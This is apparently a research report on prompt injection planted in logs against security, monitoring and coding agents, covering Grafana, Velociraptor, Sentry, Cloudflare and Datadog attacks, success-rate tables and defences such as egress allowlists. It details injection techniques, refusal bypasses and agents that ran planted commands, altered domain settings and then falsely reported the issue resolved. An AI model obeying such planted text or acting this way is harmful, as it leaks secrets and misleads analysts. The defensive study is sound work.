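| Message to the user's own inbox | A website, but no account at the company | Yes, the user must open the message | When the message loads its images |
| Logging tool | Control of an MCP server connected to the agent | No | Just before the agent answers |

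Someone may also have to start the agent. In the Supabase and Atlassian demonstrations, an employee asked it to look at the tickets. A SOC's triage agent often starts automatically when an alert appears, so an intruder can choose when it runs by triggering an alert.

The intruder in the invented incident needs the answer about host B before the defenders act on it. A Slack preview could deliver that answer while the agent is still investigating. An email would deliver it only after an analyst opened the message, but during an incident that might take only a few minutes. The detection threshold would still be useful to the intruder even if nobody opened the message all weekend.

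The routes also leave different evidence. A ticket comment preserves exactly what leaked, unless somebody deletes it, and connects the theft to the account or email address that opened the ticket. A Slack message preserves the link, including the domain that received the data, although the secret in the URL may be encoded. After a leak through a logging tool, the agent's final answer may look normal and the company may have no copy of what the attacker received. Investigators would then need a record of the agent's tool calls that includes the full text it sent.

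## Tests of whether log entries can steer security models, 2025–2026

An intruder who can only send requests to a company's server has to reach the company's security agent through the logs. Text planted in a request must survive logging, reach the model and change what the model does. Researchers have tested these steps since 2025, but most experiments cover only one or two of them.

### A phishing link in a log summary

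Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes a test that covered all three steps. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, attacked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which can explain entries in a cloud customer's logs.

They sent a web request to a program in a mock victim's Google Cloud account, with an instruction in the field that normally identifies the browser. They wrote the text so that the field seemed to end early and the rest looked like something other than log data. Google's logging service stored all of it. When the mock victim asked Gemini about the entry, the summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link. The instruction was hidden unless the user expanded the prompt details.

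The attacker needed no account and could send such a request to any of ten Google Cloud services that Tenable lists. The victim could trigger the attack by pressing a button to explain a log entry, or by asking a general question that made Gemini search the logs, such as why an app was failing for some users.

A reader who followed the link and typed in a password would give the attacker their login, but the link contained nothing from the victim's cloud account. Tenable proposed a stronger attack, in which the attacker would plant text instructing Gemini to list the company's public cloud resources, or mistakes in its access settings, and put the list in a link. The researchers thought this should work because Gemini had permission to look up that information, but they did not report trying it.

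They did get private data out of Gemini in two other ways, neither of which used a log. In one, a malicious website added searches to a visitor's search history, which Gemini read to personalise its answers. The added searches contained instructions for Gemini to put the user's saved information in a link. Clicking the link would have sent that information to the attacker.

The other flaw could be exploited without a click from the user. Gemini had a tool for reading web pages, and the researchers tried to make it visit their server at an address containing the user's saved information. Gemini refused a plain request. The researchers had seen the format of its tool calls in the display of its reasoning, and when a test prompt copied that format, Gemini complied and their server received the mock user's data. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers, but those restrictions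 did not stop this request because it came from a tool.

Google fixed all three flaws before Tenable published its findings in September 2025. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links. This change doesn't remove planted text from the model's input, and an analyst can still copy a displayed address into a browser. Google also withdrew the version of the search personalisation model that Tenable had attacked, and now stops planted instructions from sending data out through the browsing tool.

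### Getting text into the log

In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue planted instructions through a web server, in the user name of a failed remote login, and in a failed Windows login.

The Windows test depended on how much text the log would keep. The consultant found documentation that gave a 20-character limit for user names, which would have left little room for an instruction. But LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* reports that Windows recorded 120 characters in the user name and another 120 in the domain field. LevelBlue told Microsoft about the long fields before publishing the details, and Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing. That decision concerned how Windows records failed logins, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft rates prompt injection in its own security agents.

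An attacker who doesn't know which fields a company logs can try all of them. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automated this against agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The tool explored an application's public pages, then sent requests meant to cause logged errors, with planted text in every field it could safely alter. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text.

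The attack's success also depends on how a system stores the planted text. In a hotel booking application, the only records an outsider could influence were web addresses. Encoding distorted the text planted in them, and the agent sometimes ignored it. The attack worked in 82% of trials there, compared with 97% on the social network.

Blocking a request may not keep its text away from an agent. SC Media reported an attack called GhostJacking, in which text in the log of a blocked request steered a coding agent. An intruder who already controls a computer may have more places to plant text, as in the tests Nakajima (2026) ran on the forensic tool Velociraptor.

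Tests on a working company's systems would give the best evidence on this step, because software there shortens, splits and reformats log entries before storing them. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM. It also tested whether text in each field reached and steered the agents that used the SIEM. The published abstract gives no success rates or list of vulnerable fields.

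Two of the most detailed studies of model behaviour did not test whether planted text survives the logging process. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, and *LogJack* placed its planted text directly in cloud logs and other records. Their results therefore apply to text that has already survived that process.

### Getting the entry in front of the model

A SIEM can hold far more text than a model can process at once, so some log assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the stored logs for the entries most relevant to a question and gives only those to the model. If the search misses the planted entry, the attack fails, even if the model is easy to manipulate.

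The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* separately measured whether planted text was retrieved and whether the model obeyed it. The researchers planted an instruction in the browser field of a log entry to direct analysts to the attacker's email address, then asked a summariser about suspicious file access and logins. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), which covered five small open models, three log sizes and three ways of planting the text.

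The table shows the average success rate for each combination.

| Planted text | 10 log entries | 50 log entries | 100 log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain entry | 60.4% | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| One entry disguised as a security event | 55.6% | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% |
| Several entries | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |

In two of the nine combinations, the attack success rate was zero because the model never saw the planted text. In two others, the rate was zero even though the search retrieved the planted entry every time, which is evidence that the model resisted the attack. Adding more planted entries did not reliably help the attacker. With ten log entries, it cut the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the repeated text looked like noise.

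The result for ten entries may be the most relevant to a security agent. Although a SIEM contains millions of entries, an agent investigating an alert narrows its search to one address, machine or period. In the invented incident, a search for the address that caused the errors would return mostly entries the intruder wrote.

Pasquini and colleagues confirmed in tests that an intruder can also start the investigation. The requests that planted the text caused more than 100 errors in a minute, the threshold for an alert. In one demonstration, the agent first checked measurements such as memory use and network errors. On its fifth tool call, it read the web server's log, found the planted text and adopted the attacker's explanation of the fault. The attack did slightly worse on a test shop that produced more records an outsider could not influence, because the agent was less likely to open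 a record containing the planted text.

Some systems give the model much less data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network that produced about 420,000 events a day. Ordinary software combined the suspicious ones into 85 alerts for the model. The model received at most 25 events with each alert, and the software cut the free text in each event to 400 characters. An intruder's text could reach the model only as part of activity that already looked suspicious, but that may not be much of an obstacle for someone who is attacking the network anyway.

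### Removing or filtering the planted text

Defenders can also change log entries before the model reads them. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that removes the parts outsiders can write. Before deploying the agent, defenders send a harmless marker through every public input and note where it appears in the logs. Software then replaces the text in those places with a label such as "User 12", always using the same label for the same text. The agent can still tell that two errors involved the same user, and human operators can still read the original log. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded.

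The defence works only for inputs that the defenders found during setup. It also depends on the text being of little use. Pasquini and colleagues found that this was true for diagnosing faults, but it is often untrue in a SOC.

Filters can leave the text in place and block only what looks like an injection, but they differ widely in how much they catch. In *LogJack*, most of the 32 attack texts imitated ordinary troubleshooting advice. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's detected none. Both recognised the same texts when the researchers removed the surrounding log format. When this was reported to Google, the company replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters were outside its reward programme.

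Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* by using a language model to check each log message before passing it on. This filter caught 94.5% of 200 attack texts, while an unprotected model used as the detector caught 25.0%. The filter wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

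The tests of these filters used different attacks. Koutidis and colleagues took their texts from public collections of harmful requests to chatbots, put them in log format and disguised some with encoding or unusual characters. A request for something obviously harmful stands out in a log more than a false repair instruction does, so the 94.5% figure is weak evidence that the filter would catch text written for a particular security agent.

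### Summaries that mislead the reader

LevelBlue's three tests show how planted text can change a summary without leaving any sign of the change. In the web server and remote login tests, the model reported a false source address. In the Windows test, it also replaced the attacking computer's name with that of a payroll workstation, then advised the analyst to investigate the false address. The consultant used a different unnamed model for each type of log and reported four successes, two of them with the web server's log, but did not say how many attempts failed. LevelBlue suggests that a real attacker would go on to steal data, but the tests did not include data theft.

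The summaries in *The blind sentinel* could lead to a leak because they gave the analyst the attacker's email address as a place to send information. One presented the address as the contact required by the SOC's own procedures, and another contained an instruction to email it within 24 hours.

This attack relies on a person to send the data out. The summariser had no tool for sending anything, so limiting its network connections would not have helped. An analyst who believed the summary might email the log extracts and their own notes from a normal work account. In the invented incident, an analyst asking for help with host A might mention whether the team suspected any other machines. The Emerging Evaluations Project did not test whether analysts would follow the advice, and an unfamiliar outside address might make some of them suspicious.

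The models varied widely in how often they followed the attacker's instruction. With ten log entries and a disguised instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the attacker's address in every run and Mistral 7B in 98% of runs. Phi-3 Mini gave it in only 2.4% of runs across all nine combinations. The researchers warn that a model may resist an attack because it is bad at following instructions in general, which would also make it a worse assistant.

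Pandey and Bhujang found that summaries were easier to manipulate than verdicts or recommendations. They tested four kinds of planted text: an order for the model to ignore its instructions, a message supposedly from the security team, a fake end of the log followed by a conclusion that the activity was harmless, and text made to look like encoded data. The model had to classify a log entry, summarise it or recommend a response, with one of four levels of defence, making 48 combinations with 120 malicious entries each.

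The fake ending worked on 96% of undefended summaries. The model rarely labeled the activity harmless. More often it left out the attack, played it down or wrote that nobody needed to act, so a check only for a false "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these failures. Telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless, and the fake encoding failed on every task.

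With no defence, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. The average fell to 17.3% when the researchers put each field inside labelled tags and told the model not to trust the contents. Deleting suspicious phrases as well brought it down to 13.2%. The lowest average, 11.8%, came from keeping the tags and limiting the model's answer to a few fixed choices.

The defense with the lowest average did not work best against every attack. False claims of authority fooled the classifier 68% of the time with no defense, 15% with tags and 33% with fixed choices. The averages also depend on which attacks the researchers included. Without the fake-encoding attack, the undefended average would be about 35% and the lowest about 16%.

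Limiting a model to prepared sentences may protect against leaks better than these figures suggest. The model may pick the wrong sentence, but it can't copy a cloud key pair into it. It could still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question if the intruder could see which sentence it picked.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it no tools. They also wrote a simple program, based on earlier research, to predict how a model would behave. It predicted that direct instructions would fool the undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero. Attack success rates measured on one generation of models can therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

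### Alerts closed by a cover story

A triage agent that closes a real alert can hide an attack from the SOC. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson changed one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single field could change an agent's verdict. The agent's explanation still made sense, so a reviewer might not notice the mistake.

Canale tested newer models in November 2026. Fixed instructions, such as an order to classify the activity as harmless, did not make Gemini 4 close any cases, and in some cases they led it to treat the activity as more suspicious. They did make a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, close one case.

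Canale then had another model write the planted text and try again after seeing the verdict. The texts that worked were cover stories that, for example, described the intruder's activity as routine maintenance or gave a ticket number to justify it. Gemini 4 had already closed four of 28 attack cases with no planted text. Cover stories made it close four of the other 24, or 17%, all on the first attempt. A rule that let the model close only lower-risk alerts, and only when it was at least 90% confident, reduced that share to 8%.

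Most of the attempts backfired and made the model classify the activity as malicious. A real attacker would also rarely see the verdict after each try. In a test of a complete detection system, cover stories hid none of the seven attacks they were meant to conceal, because each attack had also set off another alert that stayed open.

A cover story can mislead an agent without containing an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may miss it. To cause a leak, the story would have to make sending data seem like a reasonable next step. The tests of agents that can run commands show how planted text can make a harmful action look reasonable.

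### Commands from the log

The text that Pasquini and colleagues planted gave a false cause for the errors and a harmful fix, such as installing an older, vulnerable version of a program. Agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1 than on the older GPT-4o, but still succeeded in more than four-fifths of its trials. Ten ordinary prompt injections, tested on the easiest target, all failed, and the agent recognised the text as an attack in about half of those trials.

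*LogJack* tested eight models as assistants for debugging cloud software. Each model could read logs and request commands, which the test software intercepted without running. In the "active" condition, the researchers told the model that it could use commands to investigate and fix problems. Each model completed 160 trials, five for each of 32 attack texts.

Llama 3.3 70B requested the planted command, word for word, in 86.2% of these trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in 19.4% of trials it requested other commands that the researchers classed as dangerous, even though it often identified the injection in the log. It requested no such commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text may have influenced it even though it didn't copy the command.

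Llama requested dangerous commands in 44% of trials even when the logs were harmless. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already finished. Part of its weakness was therefore a general tendency to run whatever commands it read.

Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything made a large difference. Llama's rate fell to 30.0%, and no other model's was above 1.9%. This is encouraging for triage agents, which mainly need to investigate. But an enrichment lookup is part of an investigation, so a model that obeyed the instruction might still look up a domain that the attacker had planted.

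### Why these rates do not give the chance of a leak

These percentages measure misleading summaries, closed alerts, proposed repairs and requested commands, not how often private data reached an attacker. Some of the commands in *LogJack* would have sent data out, but the published rates combine them with attempts to change permissions or install software. Koutidis and colleagues list stealing log content through the model's reply as an attacker goal, but their 94.5% is the share of attack texts the filter detected. Tenable's server did receive private data, but from a test prompt, and the researchers did not report how often this worked.

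A model may follow one part of an attack and refuse another. In one *LogJack* trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified and removed a suspicious address for sending data out, but still requested the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on whether the attacker wanted to change the setting or obtain the data.

Multiplying the rates from different studies would not reliably estimate the chance of a leak, because the studies used different models, logs and wording. An attacker also needs only one record to survive and can choose the fields that work, so the 29 records from 120 requests do not mean that planted text has a 24% chance of surviving. Even an agent that obeys the text can leak a secret only if it has one to send and an open outbound channel.

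A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the same model may reject the same trick every time. Repeating text can also make an attack less effective, as it did in the ten-entry tests, or draw an analyst's attention.

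A SOC could measure the risk for its own agent more directly. It could put a fake key pair in a test case file, send the planted text through an ordinary web request, and let the agent investigate with its usual tools and restrictions. The testers would then count how many times the key pair reached a server they controlled.

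## Attacks on monitoring and forensic agents, 2026

Between April and August 2026, researchers presented three sets of attacks in which planted text led an agent to send data out or change a company's settings. The targets were an assistant in a monitoring system, an agent that investigates compromised computers, and coding agents that engineers use to look into errors.

### An image request from Grafana

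Grafana is software that charts an organisation's monitoring data. It can hold financial figures, customer records and measurements from computers and networks, and its AI assistant can read logs. In April, Noma Security disclosed GrafanaGhost, an attack on this assistant. Noma's researchers had earlier taken sales leads from Salesforce's Agentforce.

The attacker starts outside the company and has no login. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* explains that the attacker crafts a web address with extra values at the end, which Grafana handles as a log entry. The assistant receives hidden instructions when it processes that entry. It could leak data without a tool for sending messages because it could already read private data and include images in its answers.

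The researchers bypassed two defences. Grafana checked image addresses and blocked those that led to other websites, but the researchers wrote an external address in a form that passed as internal. The model also identified the first planted instructions as an attack and refused them. The researchers then found a keyword that made the model treat the request as legitimate.

After that, the attack worked like the earlier image leaks in chat assistants, putting private data in the address of an image on the attacker's server. Grafana Labs, which makes the software, quickly patched the part that displays images. The patch stops data from leaking this way, but an outsider may still be able to get text into a log that the assistant reads.

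### The dispute over user action

Noma said the attack ran automatically and entirely in the background with "zero user interaction", so nobody had to click a malicious link. The victim would see no error message, and the company's security chief would see what looked like a typical day of charts and data, according to SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*. Noma later answered Grafana's objections by insisting that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran silently, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev.

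Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, denied that the GrafanaGhost attack was "zero-click" or could run silently or in the background. He said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. In his full statement, printed in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, he also said that Grafana had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw and that no data leaked from Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service.

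The disagreement may be partly about what counts as user interaction. SecurityWeek reports that the attack begins when a user interacts with a log entry, but Noma may not count such routine work as interaction. Whether the assistant warned the user, however, is a question of fact. A model can give a warning in one run and obey in the next, so a count of trials would help settle the question, but neither CyberScoop nor SecurityWeek reports one.

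Outside experts also disagreed. Bradley Smith, deputy security chief at BeyondTrust, said the attack's success would depend on whether a company had turned on the AI features and whether it restricted outgoing connections. He suggested to Hackread that the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, thought the attack proved defences at a network's edge were not enough.

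If Grafana is right, a similar SOC triage agent that starts automatically would probably be safer than Grafana's assistant, because no user would be there to tell it to ignore its own warning. If Noma is right, the agent could write the image into its summary without a warning, and the data would leak when an analyst opened the case.

### A forensic tool with its own way out

Investigators use Velociraptor to collect evidence from an organisation's computers and run commands on them. Yusuke Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, attacked an agent connected to Velociraptor through MCP and presented the results at the Black Hat Asia conference.

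In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's attacker had already taken over a Windows computer that Velociraptor monitored. This attacker has more access than someone who can only send web requests, but the intruder in the invented incident has the same access to host A. Nakajima planted his text in a scheduled task, which is an instruction for Windows to run a program at a set time. Intruders often use scheduled tasks to restart their malware, so an agent looking for signs of a lasting break-in has good reason to read them. In a second version, he put the text in the headers of a web server's reply, which the agent read while looking up a suspicious connection.

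Velociraptor's results reach the model in JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data starts and ends. This structure may not protect a model from planted instructions, although many people assume it does. Nakajima's text included punctuation that imitated the end of one result and the start of another, so the model could mistake what followed for something other than evidence.

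To get the agent to act, the scheduled task also included an instruction to open a note on the same computer as part of the investigation. The agent then received the next instruction in the result of its own tool call. Nakajima found that requests were more likely to succeed if they sounded like forensic work. The model was more likely to treat a direct request to run a program as a possible attack.

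He used this method to take control of the Windows computer with Velociraptor's high privileges, then extended his control to a Linux computer. To steal data, he used a Velociraptor server function that sends evidence to an outside AI model for analysis. This function came with the tool, so nobody had to add an email account or a webhook to send data out.

Nakajima describes the destination once as an interface that the attacker controls and once as OpenAI's. The difference would matter to a defender because an allowlist could block an unknown server, but a company that used the function normally would have to permit OpenAI's address. If the data went to OpenAI, the attacker would need some way to read it, perhaps by making the agent use the attacker's own account.

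Nakajima mostly chose models that an organisation can run on its own computers, to avoid exposing sensitive forensic evidence to an outside service. The enrichment function would undo that precaution, because a tool that calls an outside service can leak a case file even when the company runs its own model.

### What Nakajima's 800 trials measured

Nakajima gives no success rate for the data theft. His 800 trials measured a different attack, in which the planted text was meant to make the agent report that it had found no threat. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times. The table shows how many times out of 50 the agent hid the evidence.

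| Model | Strict JSON answer | Concise evaluation | Brief review | Casual request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6 | 17 | 48 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 22 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 5 | 17 | 0 |

With the strict request, the attack worked 12% of the time on gpt-oss-120B and never on the other three models. With the brief review, it worked in 151 of 200 trials. The attack worked every time on Qwen, the model Nakajima used for his other experiments, when the analyst asked less formally, though it had never worked there with the strict request.

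Nakajima attributes the low rates to the strict request's fixed format and goals, which left the model little room to change its answer or wander off the task. But unlike the casual request, the strict one also told the model to work in steps and to look for high privileges and odd file paths. It included a sample answer that already marked the computer as suspicious, and the model might have copied it. Nakajima reports no trials on a clean computer, which would have tested for such copying. The low rates therefore apply to the whole request, and a SOC that adopted only the JSON format might get worse results.

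They also give little information about leaks. A strict format controls the agent's final answer, but a leak through a tool happens before the agent writes that answer. The agent could send a key pair to an outside service, then return a correct report in perfect JSON. Nakajima also recommends that a person check each response for suspicious operations. That check would come too late to stop a leak, and the person could miss it if the response did not list the tool calls.

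Velociraptor's permissions offer better protection. The attacks that ran commands or stole data assumed that the agent had administrator access. Nakajima found that the narrower investigator role is typically enough for forensic work. It lets the agent collect evidence but blocks functions that run commands or operate on the server, including the AI enrichment. Velociraptor enforces the role regardless of the model's output, so it would block a manipulated agent's attempt to send data through the enrichment.

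The investigator role does not stop an attacker from hiding evidence or casting suspicion on a harmless program, because the agent can make those mistakes just by reading and writing text. The role also might not limit the agent's other connections. Nakajima's laboratory included a separate service for analysing suspicious items, and an agent with access to such a service might still leak a short answer through a lookup.

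### A false error report in Sentry

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, published its first attack on June 9. The attack exploited Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications so that developers can fix the errors.

An application uses an address and a key to send its errors to Sentry. When the application runs in a visitor's browser, the key has to be in the website's code, where anyone can read it. Sentry considers this safe because the key can only submit errors, not read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains how an attacker can use the key to submit a false error with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing it. The attacker's text can be much longer and better formatted than text placed in a user name.

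Later, a developer asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to deal with the open errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the false advice for a known solution, and runs a command that installs the attacker's software package. The package runs on the developer's computer with the developer's privileges, so it can collect cloud keys, access tokens for GitHub and Sentry, and the addresses of private code repositories, then send them to the attacker.

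The model only has to start a program that finds and sends the secrets. Unlike in the Grafana attack, the model never has to handle them itself, so neither telling it never to reveal a password nor filtering its answers would prevent the leak. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reported that agents ran the attacker's code even when their users had told them to ignore instructions of this kind.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would let a stranger send them false errors. Theft also requires an agent that reads the errors and is allowed to run commands. More worryingly, Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on its planted errors, and confirmed this at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but it is better evidence than an attack on a laboratory copy, because the agents presumably had the permissions and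 approval settings the organisations used every day.

### GhostJacking

At DEF CON 34 in Las Vegas in August, Tenet's researchers extended the method to two other services and called the wider attack GhostJacking. The part most relevant to a SOC began with a request that a firewall had already blocked.

Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When its firewall blocks a malicious request, it logs the browser field exactly as the sender wrote it. Tenet put an instruction in that field, disguised as output from a security scanner. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that when an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instruction, changed the company's domain settings, and said the problem was resolved.

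The demonstration used Cursor as the agent, with one connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another for changing the company's settings. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Cursor altered the record that maps the domain to a network address and added one that makes one name an alias of another. These changes would let the attacker redirect website and email traffic. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable, including six in the Fortune 500.

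Customers' computers and other companies' mail servers would send the data to the attacker after the agent's request, when they looked up the domain and received the attacker's address. The request itself contained no secrets. An allowlist for the agent's connections would not have helped, because the agent contacted only Cloudflare. Removing the agent's permission to change domain settings would have stopped the attack, and an agent doesn't need that permission to explain why a firewall blocked a request.

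The attack on Datadog, a monitoring service, was closer to the one on Sentry. Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys that let outsiders add entries to companies' Datadog logs. It used one of them to plant a false, urgent diagnosis. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent ran the attacker's command, which stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the computer's settings.

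Tenet later used Sentry again to attack two agents in sequence. Seer, Sentry's own error-analysis agent, read the planted text and presented the attacker's solution as its own conclusion. Cursor then queried Sentry about the error, received Seer's analysis and ran the malicious package. Something similar could happen in a SOC where one agent triages alerts and another carries out the response. The second agent might treat every field in a raw log as untrusted but accept the first agent's summary, which repeats what the attacker wrote.

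Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, and says the companies fixed what they could before the talk but acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying weakness from their side. The customer decides whether an agent that reads a log can also change settings or run programs. Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that restricts what coding agents can do. Anthropic patched a separate data leak that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop.

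### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two studies

The attack through Cloudflare's log worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *LogJack*, the same model never requested the planted command in 160 trials.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Tenet's "9 times out of 10" may mean that it ran only ten trials, but even then the true rate would plausibly be between about 56% and nearly 100%, which is far from zero.

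Some of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. *LogJack*'s zero covers only word-for-word copies of the planted command, not the 19.4% of trials in which the model requested other dangerous commands. Tenet may have counted any change that served the attacker. Including those trials would narrow the gap, but 19.4% is still far below 90%.

The wording was probably more important. *LogJack* used the same fixed texts on every model, without adjusting them to suit this one. Tenet looked for wording that worked, and describes using one AI agent to devise an attack on another in a controlled test, where each refusal showed what the target would accept. The 90% may therefore be the result for a single text that Tenet kept because it worked, while the zero covers a whole collection of texts, good and bad. Anyone can use Claude Code, so a real attacker could practise on it in the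 same way before sending anything to a victim. Practising on a security agent that a vendor sells only to large companies would be harder.

The agents also had different jobs. Claude Code is a finished product with its own instructions and tools, and Tenet had connected it to the system that the planted text was meant to make it change, while *LogJack* tested the model as a debugging assistant. Correcting a domain record in response to a scanner's finding looks like an ordinary repair, but some of *LogJack*'s commands would have sent data to an outside address, which looks more suspicious.

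The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Running Tenet's text through *LogJack*'s test, and *LogJack*'s texts through Claude Code, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the agent. Until someone does this, a SOC should not treat a result of zero from one set of attacks as a property of the model.

### Looking for a theft outside the laboratory

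None of these researchers reported a criminal stealing data through a deployed security agent. Grafana found no sign that anyone had exploited its flaw, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as laboratory tests.

Criminals have at least tried to influence AI systems that analyse their work. Nakajima cites a malware sample that the security company Check Point described in 2025. Its author had included an instruction for any model examining it to report that it had found no malware, in order to avoid detection. An attacker who can plant such an instruction could also plant a request for data, but this sample did not contain one.

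In the best-known theft involving a company's own AI tool, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story based on Binance's first report, traces the break-in to June, when an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September a software engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake job. On October 20, nine days before the theft, the hackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other developers' systems.

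Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack and that none of the other steps needed a model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He called the hack the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI.

Neither account explains what the tool was for, what, if anything, it disclosed to the attacker, or whether planted text was involved. The attacker may not have needed planted text, because someone who controls an employee's computer can often use the company's tools as that employee and ask for information directly. Similarly, an intruder on an analyst's computer could ask a security agent whether host B was in the case file. The Binance theft is evidence that intruders will use a company's internal AI once they are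 inside, but it isn't a confirmed case of a security agent leaking an investigation.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because such a leak can look like routine work. Sasi Levi, who leads vulnerability research at Noma, told CyberScoop that ordinary monitoring tools are not designed to determine whether a user or a planted instruction prompted an AI system's outgoing request. Noma sells security for AI systems, so its researchers have an interest in saying this, but the three sets of attacks support the point. Grafana's page loaded an image. Velociraptor's server sent evidence to an AI model through a function built for that purpose. In the Cloudflare attack, an agent with permission to change domain settings changed them, then reported to the analyst that it had solved the problem.

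These actions can still leave records. A company that keeps full web addresses could find the Grafana request, and anyone who looked up the hijacked domain would see that it now pointed somewhere else. But to recognise the action as theft, an investigator would have to connect it to the text the agent had read just before. That text might be in the browser field of one blocked request among thousands, in a log the company had asked the agent to read in place of its analysts.

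## Restricting where an agent can send data

A SOC may not recognise a theft afterwards if the agent sent the data through a tool it uses every day. With an egress restriction, ordinary software checks the destination of each request the model writes before any data leaves. A planted instruction can change the request, but it cannot change or bypass the check unless the agent has a tool that can edit the settings or reach the network another way.

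Telling the model where it may send data is much weaker, because planted text may override the instruction.

### Five restrictions, from strongest to weakest

The strongest restriction is to give the agent no outbound tools. The software that runs the model executes only the tools on its list, so a request for an unlisted email tool does nothing. The agent can still search the SIEM and write its verdict in the SOC's own case system. The page that displays the verdict must block outside images and links, since these can send data out without a tool. Any tool that runs scripts must also be removed, unless its network access is blocked separately.

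The next strongest restriction is to fix the recipient in the connector. The model writes the message, and the connector adds the address and the credentials. If planted text names a different address, the model has no field to put it in. The model can still include a link in the message, and a Slack link preview leaked data from a private channel this way.

An allowlist of exact addresses or accounts lets the agent choose among approved destinations, such as four ticket queues or ten colleagues, and the connector blocks anything else. For web requests, a proxy usually checks the address. The proxy is a server that all the agent's traffic has to pass through, and it must decrypt that traffic to compare full addresses. The network also has to block connections that bypass the proxy, or a script could avoid the check.

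An allowlist of domains is relatively easy to run. A firewall or proxy can enforce it without decrypting traffic, and a browser can use a content security policy to enforce one when it displays the agent's answers. But the agent can still send data to any page on an allowed domain and, on many sites, to any customer's account. An entry may also cover more than the domain it names. For example, in the tool that lets Claude read web pages, described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, an entry for a domain also covers all its subdomains, although developers can limit an entry to one section of a site.

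A blocklist is the weakest option because it names forbidden destinations and permits all others. The same software enforces blocklists and allowlists, and the model can't override either. But an attacker can get around a blocklist by registering a domain that isn't on it, which takes a few minutes. Anthropic also warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical, so a domain that looks familiar may be a different one. A blocklist would miss the lookalike, and an administrator might add it to an allowlist by mistake.

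Blocklists are still useful for refusing servers that criminals are known to use. They could also exclude one risky part of a large permitted domain, but Anthropic's tool doesn't accept an allowlist and a blocklist in the same request.

### A default list that did not restrict anything

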